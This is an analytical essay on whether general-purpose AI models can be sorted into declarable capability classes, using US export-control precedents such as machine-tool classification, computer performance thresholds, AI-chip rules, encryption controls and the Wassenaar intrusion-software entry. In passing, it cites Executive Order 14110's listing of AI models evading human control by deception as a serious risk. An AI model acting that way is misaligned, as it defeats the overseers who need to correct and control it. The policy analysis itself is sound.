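# Can the capabilities of general-purpose AI models be sorted into declarable classes?

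## What a declarable class is, and how export control classifies goods and software

Export control laws require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. Officials list the sensitive items by their technical features, and sellers work out which description, if any, fits what they sell. Each category is a declarable class, which means a supplier can assign an item to it before release, based on stated facts that someone else can check. Governments and AI companies have recently tried to sort AI models into classes too, but it is far from obvious that this can be done.

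Suppose a company sells a language model and declares that it is for coding and customer service. The buyer learns which uses the company intends to support, and perhaps which ones it will close an account for. But the buyer still doesn't know whether the model can write a convincing fraud letter or break into someone else's network. The buyer also doesn't know what the model will do when a user asks for either, or when it runs unattended for hours with access to tools.

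### Tasks, classes and scope

A capability is what a model can do when competently prompted, equipped and tested, even if nobody has asked it to yet. Including untried abilities makes capabilities awkward to declare, because what testers find depends partly on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out the most a model can do. A general-purpose model is an AI model that performs many different kinds of task and was not built for any one of them. Its scope is the set of tasks, tools, users or purposes that the supplier or a regulator permits.

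A declaration like "coding and customer service" presupposes that someone has already divided up the tasks. The tidy form of such a division is a partition, in which the classes do not overlap and together cover every case. Write T for the set of all tasks and C₁, …, Cₙ for the classes. Then

Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j, and C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ = T.

A scope S is the union of the permitted classes. If the permitted classes are coding (C₁) and customer service (C₂), then S = C₁ ∪ C₂, and everything in C₃ to Cₙ is not permitted.

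Now let K be the set of tasks the model can do, and D the set of tasks it actually does in use. D is necessarily a subset of K. The declaration describes the model's abilities only if K lies inside S. It correctly predicts what the model does in use if D lies inside S, which is a weaker condition. For a general-purpose model, K will almost always include tasks outside S, so something besides the declaration, such as a filter, a contract or an operator who monitors use, has to keep D inside S.

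The partition is also harder to draw than the notation makes it look. T is enormous. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) counted any task on which humans or animals use their intelligence as a possible target for AI. A task's class can also depend on who asks for it. Probing a login page for weaknesses is ordinary coding work when the site's owner asks for it and a break-in when a stranger does, though the commands may be identical. Including the purpose in the task's description restores the partition, but then nobody can determine the class from the model or its output alone. In a long job, every step may also fall in a permitted class even though the job as a whole does not.

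### Two meanings of "dual-use"

Export officials use "dual-use" for items that have both innocent and dangerous uses, and AI researchers have borrowed the term but changed its meaning. In *Export Controls* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, applies it to items with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced semiconductors and radars. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers most of these controls, uses a slightly broader definition. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* describes dual-use items as mainly commercial items that could also be used in conventional arms or weapons of mass destruction, or to abuse human rights.

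Writers on AI often use "dual-use" more broadly still, for anything that people can use for good or for harm. Brundage and colleagues use both senses, calling AI dual-use because it serves civilian and military purposes and, more broadly, beneficial and harmful ones. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, President Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His examples were helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception, which has no obvious civilian use.

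A model that helps criminals defraud pensioners is dual-use in the broad sense, but it has no military application. A control list designed to keep equipment from rival armed forces therefore has no natural category for it.

### From datasheet to licence

The American rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), set out the most explicit procedure. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* takes an exporter through 29 steps, most of which establish five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The machine tool example below follows the real order of the steps, but its measurements and threshold are invented.

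A firm makes a computer-controlled milling machine. According to the datasheet, the machine has five axes and can return its cutter to the same position to within 0.8 micrometres. The firm also makes a cheaper model that can do this to within 3 micrometres.

The firm first checks that no other agency has exclusive jurisdiction over the item. This includes consulting the State Department's Munitions List. Under the order of review that the trade site CustomsMobile reproduces, an item described on that list is a defence article, and the exporter need not consult the Commerce Department's list. If the product had been software or technical knowledge, the firm would also have asked whether it was already public, because published software mostly falls outside the regulations. The exceptions are some encryption code and files used to make firearms.

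Next the firm looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to BIS's *Classify your item*, the first digit gives the broad category, the letter after it the product group, and the last three digits the particular entry. Machine tools are under 2B001. The firm then compares its datasheet with the entry's control parameters, the measurable features that decide whether an item is on the list. If the entry covers five-axis machines that repeat to one micrometre or better, the 0.8-micrometre machine is on the list and the cheaper one is not. If no other entry describes the cheaper machine, it falls into the residual class, EAR99, which BIS describes as a "basket" for whatever the entries leave out.

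Spare parts and drawings need different treatment, since a spindle has no positioning accuracy of its own. For these, the regulations use two defined terms. A part or a piece of software is "specially designed" if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the listed performance, or if it is for use in or with a listed item. This definition is very broad, so it has six release paragraphs that exclude some items. One excludes screws, washers and similar fasteners. Another excludes parts and software that the maker developed for general purposes, with no particular product or type of product in mind, provided that documents from the time of development confirm this. The other term, "required", applies to technology and software, and covers only the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. That would include the firm's method for correcting positioning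 errors but not its instructions for painting the casing.

Both terms rely on an engineer being able to trace a given performance to a given part. This is usually possible with a milling machine, but experiments would have to show whether anyone can do it with a trained neural network. The release for general-purpose parts also fits AI poorly, because lacking a particular purpose helps to free a component from control under the export rules, whereas generality is a large part of what worries people about AI models.

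Once the firm has classified its item, it checks the destination. BIS lists one or more reasons for control under each entry. In BIS's own example, entry 6A007, the reasons are national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The firm finds the column for each reason on a chart of countries and checks it against the row for the customer's country. An X in any of those cells means that the firm needs a licence, unless a standing licence exception applies. If there is no X, the list itself does not require a licence.

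The firm still has to check the user and the end use, even for the cheap machine, because most of these restrictions apply to EAR99 items as well. It checks the customer against the government's lists of barred and restricted parties. One of them, the Entity List, had more than 2,600 entries in 92 countries at the end of fiscal year 2023. The firm also considers what the customer wants the machine for, since end-use rules, including the catch-all rules for unlisted goods, can require a licence whatever the machine's specifications. BIS lets an exporter take the customer's word unless there are "red flags", such as an order that does not match the buyer's needs, a customer who declines the usual installation, or 120-volt equipment bound for a 220-volt country. Exporters may not avoid responsibility by telling their sales staff not to ask.

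So the firm may need a licence to export the precise machine to one country but not to another. It may also need one for the cheap machine if the buyer is on the Entity List. The firm applies to BIS for the licence, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review the application. In fiscal year 2023, BIS approved 85% of applications, denied 2% and returned the rest without action.

The ECCN in this example describes the machine's precision. Whether the machine will cut gearbox housings or centrifuge parts is considered in the later steps. Labeling an AI model "for coding and customer service" describes its use, so in export-control terms the label is closer to a customer's assurance about what the machine is for than to a classification.

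### Who classifies, and what is in the basket

Exporters do nearly all of the classifying. They can ask the manufacturer for the code, work it out themselves, or request a ruling from BIS, but they remain responsible for the classification, and an honest mistake does not remove the need for a licence. In fiscal year 2023 BIS closed 3,700 classification requests, 1,100 of them about encryption, and took 201 days on average, compared with 38 for licence applications. GAO counted 5,577 classification requests in fiscal year 2013, so the number fell by a third over a decade in which licence applications rose by 53%. A few thousand rulings a year is very little for a country that exports roughly two trillion dollars' worth of goods annually, so the system depends on sellers knowing their products' technical specifications.

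Most trade falls into the residual class. According to BIS's *Statistical Analysis of U.S. Trade with the World 2020*, 84.8% of US exports by value in 2020 needed no licence and had no ECCN reported. This figure only approximates EAR99, because exporters need not report the code for listed items controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons. A further 10.7% had a reported code but needed no licence for that particular shipment. Another 1.5% fell under a BIS licence requirement, and about two thirds of that was exported under a standing exception. The proportions seem fairly stable. BIS's *Summary of U.S. Exports to the World Calendar Year 2014* puts the listed share of exports at 11.8%, and the same calculation for 2020 gives about 12.1%. The EU figures measure the trade that authorities approved, and that share is also small. The European Commission reported €77.6 billion of authorised dual-use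 trade for 2024, or 3% of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world.

GAO's *Analysis of Data for Exports Regulated by the Department of Commerce* (2006) lists industrial machinery, chemicals, computers and semiconductors among the largest unlicensed exports in EAR99, the basket class for unlisted items. The control list covers the same kinds of goods, but these items fall below its thresholds or outside its wording. In BIS's 2020 ranking of classes by denied licence applications, EAR99 came first with 110, and a class of electronic components came second with 31. An unlisted item needs a licence only because of its destination, buyer or intended use, so the item's class did not trigger the licence requirement in these EAR99 cases.

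A control list with a residual class is therefore a partition in the formal sense, at least when exporters follow the order of review. But the list is complete by definition because the residual class takes everything else, so its completeness is no evidence that the dangerous items are in the other classes. BIS can partly remedy this by placing an item in a temporary series of codes, 0Y521, while officials decide whether to write a proper entry, but someone has to notice the item first.

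### Five tests for a class

This procedure suggests five tests that one can put to any proposed class, whether of machines, software or AI models.

1. Is the boundary clear? Two competent people with the same facts should reach the same answer. A figure in micrometres does well here, once everyone agrees how to measure it. "Specially designed" does worse, since it turns partly on what the developers had in mind.

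2. Do the classes cover everything dangerous? The EAR99 denials show that a list can miss a good deal and the wider system still catch some of it, but only by looking at customers.

3. Does the supplier know the class before release? The milling-machine firm can measure its product on the factory floor. An AI developer has to declare capabilities that may include some nobody has tried to elicit.

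4. Can an outsider check it? In IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, observes that verifying a classification takes as much effort as making one. Its own small trial hints that AI may lower the cost: Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a controlled chipmaking machine from its product name, though in another answer it leaned on hints in the question. Use is harder to check than precision, and officials mostly check it late. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* records 1,840 end-use checks, of which only 54 took place before shipment. Still, there is an object to go and look at. The convictions in the same report include one, with a sentence of 33 months, in a case about a jig grinder (a very precise machine tool) for Russia.

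5. Does the class last? BIS warns exporters that codes change over time, but there it is the list that moves while the machine stays as it was, or wears out. Software can change after the sale. A supplier can update a model overnight, and a customer can connect it to new tools the next morning, so that a declaration which was accurate on the day of release no longer fits the thing in use.

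## Computers and chips: control by a performance number

A milling machine's precision limits what it can make, so measuring it gives some indication of the machine's uses. But a computer that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion, given the right program and data, and no measurement of the hardware will show which use the buyer has in mind. This makes the computer the closest precedent for a general-purpose AI model. Officials rated each computer with a single number for its speed and required a licence above a threshold, rather than trying to sort computers by the calculations they might run.

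According to BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), such a rating has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for any given computer. A computer's use depends largely on its software, so by requiring independence from software, officials deliberately left use out of the class and relied on a property of the hardware that an engineer could calculate.

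### The MTOPS thresholds

From August 1991 to April 2006, the performance number used for control was composite theoretical performance, a peak figure measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). GAO explained in 1998 that a higher rating meant more raw computing power in principle but did not indicate a machine's actual speed on a particular application.

Computers improved so quickly that any fixed limit soon went out of date. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called static supercomputer thresholds obsolete, in an appendix, in the year the measure came into use. The table gives the later limits, most of them from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. From 1996 the figures are for "tier 3", a group of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, where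 American officials saw a risk of weapons proliferation or diversion.

| Date | Licence threshold in MTOPS | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Commerce Department's definition of a high-performance computer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | New technology and a wider range of applications |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian users, 2,000 for military and weapons users | A Stanford study expected machines up to 7,000 to be widely available by 1997 |
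| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Officials considered machines at the old levels too widespread to control |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 civilian | Rapid technological change |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users | Rapid technological change |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton saw no meaningful control standard left, but a statute required controls |
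| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors were reaching the market |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about every year. It mostly followed the market, and the 2002 limit exactly matched the rating of a popular 32-processor server. By 2004 a new desktop computer rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits many office machines would have needed a licence to be exported to civilian buyers in China.

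The 1996 rules also tried to account for use by setting a lower performance limit for military buyers. Exporters had to decide which customers were military, and GAO thought this was particularly difficult in China, where the information needed was sometimes available only to the US government. Seventeen computers had already been sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid an $8.5 million fine. Clinton abolished the separate military limit in August 2000.

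### How to choose the threshold

The 1996 limits drew heavily on Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), the Stanford study in the table, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. Its test for a workable threshold has two bounds. Let L be the performance of the best computers that governments can no longer keep from spreading, and U the performance that an important military application needs. A threshold T makes sense only if

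L < T < U.

If the threshold T is below L, sellers have to apply for licences while buyers get equivalent machines elsewhere. If T is above U, a buyer can do the dangerous work on a machine that needs no licence. Once L overtakes U, no threshold can keep buyers from doing that work, because they can get a powerful enough machine elsewhere.

Goodman and colleagues put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. They found many American national security applications at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more, so there was still a little room for a threshold. They based their estimate of L on a machine's power, its size, how easily an owner could upgrade it, how many units the makers sold, whether they sold through resellers, and the price of an entry-level system. They also assumed that a computer became uncontrollable after two years on open sale, because owners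 would by then be replacing it and the maker might not know where the old one went.

The 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer), stated that the whole policy depends on three premises: some problems of great national security importance require high-performance computers, some countries of concern are able to pursue those problems, and the machines have features that allow effective control. It concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. It found many applications of security interest, but it was getting hard to find any that strongly satisfied all three premises.

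In its 1998 review, GAO was not satisfied that anyone had established either bound. It found that the Stanford team had offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. One of the team's criteria was the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult, which it had put anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The team also had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers, although this was part of its assignment. Its principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. The Defense Department had made no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. Officials could not explain why they set the threshold for military users at 2,000 MTOPS when, according to their own study, all computers below 4,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable.

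GAO surveyed suppliers itself and concluded instead that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to tier 3 countries from foreign sources without restrictions, because the few foreign competitors were in Japan, Germany and Britain, which had similar controls. The number of American computer licences had fallen from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

GAO complained for years that the executive branch had never clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each performance level. Without such a statement there is no U, and officials can only keep moving T to keep it above L. When the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO again asked for a more thorough analysis, because the President's justification had focused on the availability of the machines.

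By 2000, buyers could also get around the limit by linking many small computers into a cluster, because none of the parts needed a licence. In December of that year, GAO reported that people had used readily available components to build clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. GAO called the control system ineffective. But officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

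### Weighted teraflops

MTOPS also became a poor measure of individual machines. According to BIS, the formula greatly overstated the performance of systems built from ordinary processors relative to true supercomputers. Calculating it sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even then experts could disagree about the result. In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of governments that agrees on common control lists for arms and dual-use goods. The members accepted it unanimously, and the United States adopted it in April 2006.

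The calculation starts with each processor i. Let FPOᵢ be the number of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications it completes in one cycle, and tᵢ the length of the cycle. Its rate is

Rᵢ = FPOᵢ / tᵢ,

and the computer's rating is the weighted sum

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor, the kind used in traditional supercomputers, applies one instruction to a whole array of numbers. The resulting performance figure is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second. An engineer can usually calculate it from the manufacturer's published literature without running any tests.

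A system's rating depends heavily on what counts as one computer, as BIS's examples show. An AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 gigahertz completes two operations per cycle, so R is 0.0052 teraflops and its contribution is 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 4,096 of these processors rates 6.39 WT. If ordinary servers with four processors of the same speed are connected by Ethernet, the cluster rates 0.00624 WT however many servers it has, because the rules add up processors across machines only when specially designed hardware links them. With 4,096 processors in each system, the Cray's rating is 1,024 times the cluster's.

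Officials had dealt with the cluster problem by excluding ordinary clusters, which kept the measure easy to apply and focused it on the special-order machines that governments could still hope to control. By 2023 the threshold was 70 WT, about eleven times the rating of that Cray.

### AI chips and the A800

A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) of zero. Developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so APP, which was built for physics simulations, leaves out much of what an AI chip does. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), therefore created a separate entry, 3A090, for advanced chips going to China. BIS's stated concerns were military planning, weapons design and mass surveillance.

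Under the original entry, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. The first was arithmetic performance of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying the bit length by the number of operations. The second was exchanging data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

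Companies complained that there were several ways to count the operations, so a year later BIS tidied up the definition and renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × b.

Here b is the bit length, and MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. The exporter calculates TPP for every bit length the chip supports and takes the highest result. For example, Nvidia's A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the chip's TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the threshold of 4,800. The A100 also reached the 600-gigabyte limit, so it needed a licence.

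Nvidia responded by slowing the connections. Its A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second but kept the same 16-bit arithmetic rate, and the H800 was a similar adaptation of the more powerful H100. Both were legal, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reports that BIS believed such chips offered nearly comparable capability for training AI models.

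In October 2023 BIS removed the data-exchange condition. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a data-centre chip under a full licence requirement, so the A800 changed class without any modification to the chip.

BIS expected companies to try the obvious next step, which was to buy more chips of a smaller size. Lowering the threshold to 1,600 would have caught these, but according to CSET it would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre products. BIS added a second measure, performance density, to separate them:

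performance density = TPP / A,

where A is the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic circuits, counting only those made with modern, non-planar transistors. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a full licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Suppose two such chips both have a TPP of 2,000. If one has 300 square millimetres of logic, its density is 6.7 and it needs a licence. The other spreads the same performance over 800 square millimetres, so its density is 2.5 and it is free of the entry. For chips in between, BIS created an exception that required 25 days' notice before a shipment to China.

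A third criterion was whether the maker had "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres. If not, the entry applied only if the chip had a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the lighter notice requirement applied. Two chips with identical performance could therefore be in different classes because of a design detail, such as a connector, or because of how they were marketed. BIS had begun by measuring size alone, but it needed some evidence of intended use to avoid controlling video-game hardware.

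### Size, use and time

A performance figure is an upper limit on the speed of one machine or circuit board. The manufacturer knows it before the sale, and an official can usually check the arithmetic. Checking is harder at the design stage, because chip factories have no technology for screening customers' design files for TPP and rely mainly on the customer's word, according to CSET. BIS therefore gave the factories a cruder warning sign, a planned product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

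A computer's performance rating is a poor guide to how it can be used. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, a fraction of an ordinary desktop's rating in 2004. In a 1998 study that GAO described, the Energy Department concluded that a computer's value to a nuclear programme depended on the complexity of the weapon and, above all, on good test data. China stood to gain most, while India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their tests that May. A new nuclear state could design its simple weapons on personal computers. Computers with the same rating therefore posed different dangers in different countries, and in India's case the danger had changed within a month. Inspections did not solve this problem, because they confirmed where a computer was but not what it was running.

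Owners can also add processors later. One company told BIS that a Chinese installation below the supercomputer threshold might quietly grow past it with parts from other suppliers, making the customer's statement at the time of sale out of date. A Chinese firm can also rent a controlled chip and use it over the internet without importing it. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip controls assume an ability to verify end use, detect diversion and prevent access through cloud services or combinations of weaker chips, but provide no means of doing any of these.

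Some critics wanted governments to abolish the controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued for this in 2001 on the grounds that neither MTOPS nor any other parameter measured a computer system adequately. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, defenders replied that an imperfect benchmark was better than none and at least gave everyone a common classification. With a numerical threshold, exporters also don't have to guess a customer's intentions. This matters if China's policy of merging civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which products have a forbidden end use, as BIS argued about chipmaking in 2022.

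The other defence is that a threshold gains time. How much time depends on how far the limit is set above the power of uncontrollable machines. If that power doubles every year, a limit set at four times its current level lasts two years. BIS evidently thought that months could matter, since it defended putting the 2022 controls into force quickly by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. I expect this argument to be strongest for hardware that only a few firms can make, and much weaker once comparable parts are on open sale, as happened with clusters.

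American officials later carried the method over to AI models themselves, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

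## Encryption and intrusion software: control by what the code does

Officials deliberately ignored what a computer would be used for when they controlled its export, but they controlled encryption software because of its function. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, explained in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) that it controlled such software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", whatever ideas the code might convey to a reader. In 2013 governments tried something similar with tools for breaking into computers. Both attempts are useful precedents because a declaration about an AI model's capabilities would also have to class software by function.

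### Key lengths

Until the end of 1996 the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, spent three years under investigation for exporting munitions without a licence, as Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) recall in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*. In November 1996 President Clinton ordered officials to move encryption to the Commerce Control List. The U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) kept encryption items on the munitions list only if they were made or adapted for military applications.

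The civilian products still needed a licence for every country except Canada, but the rules were looser for those with weak encryption, as measured by key length. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and an eavesdropper can always try them one by one, so each extra bit doubles the time needed to try them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 × 10¹² possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. A computer that tests a billion keys a second would take 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key and a little over two years to try every 56-bit key.

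Mass-market (off-the-shelf) software with 40-bit keys could leave the encryption controls after a review of as little as seven days. Companies could also export 56-bit products until the end of 1998, but only if they gave the government a satisfactory plan for building or selling products with key recovery. Key recovery let officials with legal authority read a user's data without the user's knowledge. A company had to renew this permission to export every six months by showing it had kept to the plan. GAO's *Bureau of Export Administration* (1997) reported an estimate of 40 hours' paperwork for each plan.

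Key length is about as good a control parameter as a measurement in micrometres. The developer chooses it, and an outsider can check it in the specification or the code. Justifying the threshold was the hard part, as with computers, but under Clinton's order officials did not have to consider whether buyers could get equivalent encryption elsewhere. The order stated that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products were on sale, and that officials could not discuss foreign supply in public or in court without revealing classified information.

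Because the regulations controlled what encryption code did and not the ideas it expressed, they covered source code on a diskette but not the same code printed in a book. Officials reserved the option of controlling printed code that a scanner could read.

The limits did not last long. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000) let companies export encryption products with keys of any length to non-government customers in almost every country, after a technical review. A press release from the same day, *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), added that "retail" products could also go to foreign governments. According to the Federal Register (2000), the new rule also implemented a Wassenaar decision to free mass-market products with 64-bit keys from controls. Two years later, BIS (2002) extended mass-market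 treatment to products with longer keys.

The main encryption entry still sets its threshold at a key length of 56 bits, but ordinary software passed that long ago. The treatment of most products now depends on how the company sells them, to whom, and what they are mainly for.

### A messaging app and a printer

The last of these criteria became necessary because so many products encrypt something. Under BIS's guidance *Identifying Encryption Items*, a program counts as an encryption item even if the operating system does the encrypting for it, or if it contains encryption that it never uses. This definition alone would put a refrigerator with a secure internet connection in the same category as a military-grade telephone scrambler.

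In December 2009 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on an exclusion, and BIS adopted it in *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) as Note 4 to the encryption category. A product is outside the category if it meets three conditions:

1. Its primary function is not information security, computing, networking, or sending, receiving or storing information.
2. Its encryption only supports that primary function.
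3. The maker will show the authorities the technical details if they ask.

BIS defines an item's primary function as its "obvious, or main, purpose", the one that is not there to support another function.

Suppose a company makes an office printer and a messaging app, and uses the same encryption library with 256-bit keys in both. The printer encrypts queued documents on its internal drive. Its main purpose is printing, which is one of BIS's examples of an excluded function, and the encryption only protects the print jobs. So the printer is outside the encryption category, and it is EAR99 unless another entry describes it.

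The app's main purpose is sending information, so it fails the first condition and stays in the category. The company then checks whether the app is a mass-market product. If anyone can download it from an app store and it meets the other conditions, it is classified as 5D992 and, according to BIS's text of licence exception ENC, is free of the special encryption and national security controls. A version built only for foreign ministries would probably not qualify, so it would be classified under the stricter code 5D002 and the company would need a licence or an exception.

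If the company also makes the printer a file server for the office, some of the encryption supports storage, which is not the primary function. Under BIS's *5A002 a.1-a.5*, such a product is in the controlled entry if the part that does the encrypting would be in it on its own. BIS's examples, a car with a built-in mobile phone and an exercise bike with a web browser, stay out of the entry because the phone and the browser are mass-market products.

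In September 2016 (The National Law Review, *BIS Updates Encryption Controls Guidance*), the United States adopted a rewritten version of the controls. The new entry replaced the old note's list of what a product must not be with a list of what it must be. BIS states that the change does not affect the scope of the note.

Most cases are easy, but officials had to settle some with explicit exceptions. The main purpose of a box that receives films all day would seem to be receiving information, so the 2009 note includes an exception for entertainment. It also includes exceptions for mass broadcasting, digital rights management and medical records.

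BIS's guidance also compares pairs of similar products, and in each pair the more general product is the controlled one. A general-purpose laptop is in the category, but a child's laptop that connects only to a literacy site is not. The category also includes a general-purpose wireless chip but not one that communicates only with utility-meter readers, and a chat app but not an app for messaging one's car mechanic. The "specially designed" definition works the opposite way, since development for general purposes can release a component from control. An AI model that can do many things would presumably be in the category, like the general-purpose laptop. But so would every other general-purpose model, so the test could not be used to separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

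### Self-classification and the annual report

Licence exception ENC is the standing permission for encryption products that remain in the category. Before 2010, companies had to wait 30 days for a technical review of most of these products. BIS dropped the wait for less sensitive products and asked each company to register once and report its products every year. BIS described this as a shift from authorising products to authorising companies, much like a bulk licence.

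The annual report is a spreadsheet with six facts about each product: its name, model number, manufacturer, export code, type of authorisation, and a description that the company originally picked from a list of 49. Companies send it to BIS and to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. If nothing has changed since the previous year, they can send an email saying so instead.

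BIS's *License Exception ENC* now lets exporters classify less sensitive products themselves, without first submitting them for classification. The spreadsheet listing these products is due on 1 February, but Braverman and Wong (2024) note that it no longer has to include mass-market products. Exporters can also leave out any product for which they have obtained an official classification.

The 2010 rule kept stricter controls on some products. Encryption chips and toolkits, unpublished or non-standard encryption methods, and certain forensic tools still needed a 30-day review, and products that break encryption kept all their existing licence requirements. The rule also required a licence to sell governments outside a group of close allies tools that can attack or disrupt networks, so BIS already partly controlled hacking tools through the encryption in them.

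The encryption class has survived, although almost every program now uses encryption, because officials exempted products whose encryption is incidental and most of those on open sale. For much of the remainder, they require only a yearly list. BIS expected half-yearly sales reports, a separate and heavier requirement, to fall from 400 a year to fewer than 100.

All this is good evidence that companies can classify encryption products at scale, but it doesn't show that classifying them keeps strong encryption from anyone. The government gave up that aim for ordinary products in 2000. The annual report gives officials a list of products but no information about how customers use them.

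### The 2013 entry for intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement had 41 member states in 2015. They change its lists by consensus, usually at a meeting each December, and each government must then write the changes into its own law. In December 2013, after proposals by France and the United Kingdom, the members added entries for "intrusion software" and for systems that monitor internet traffic. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States* describes these proposals.

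The definition has two parts, and a program must satisfy both. First, it must be "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures. Second, it must either extract or alter data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program" so that the computer runs instructions from outside. Let A be the programs that avoid detection, B those that defeat protection, X those that extract or alter data, and M those that modify the execution path. Then the set of intrusion software is

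I = (A ∪ B) ∩ (X ∪ M).

Wassenaar members listed the systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. In a spyware product for police forces, for example, the program hidden on a suspect's phone is intrusion software, so the entry does not control it. The entry does control the server that sends out the program and collects the stolen messages, as well as the know-how for writing the next version.

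This indirect approach, which Bratus and colleagues thought sensible in itself, was apparently meant to let researchers keep exchanging samples of malicious software. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists* gives examples of controlled items, including a commercial malware toolkit for law enforcement and commercial software for penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's network to find its weaknesses. Its examples of items that are not controlled include malware samples, reports to a company that pays for news of its bugs, and open-source penetration-testing tools. Two testing tools with the same function can therefore be in different classes if one is open source and the other is sold commercially.

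Defenders of the entry thought it covered a fairly narrow set of products. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, cited the catalogues of FinFisher and Hacking Team, two sellers of spyware to governments, as examples of what the rules covered. It attributed part of the controversy to the definition being separate from the list of controlled items. Just Security, a law and policy site, reported that the drafters wanted to distinguish surveillance products from exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a particular weakness. A surveillance product needs much more human labour and a large system of software around it. FinFisher's parent company marketed its tool to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware covertly through flaws in software updates.

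### The American proposal and its critics

Bratus and colleagues had objected in October 2014, before the United States tried to put the entry into law. They understood that the entry did not control malware itself, but thought this did little to help. To defend a network, researchers need to exchange tools that find weaknesses and generate exploits automatically, and the list controlled those tools.

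They also showed that defensive programs fit the definition. Microsoft's Detours library intercepts and changes the normal execution of other programs. Developers use it to patch security holes, monitor software and find errors. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering how the operating system ran, which let it protect users to whom Microsoft offered nothing comparable. In their view, the drafters had treated a general technique as if intrusion were its only use.

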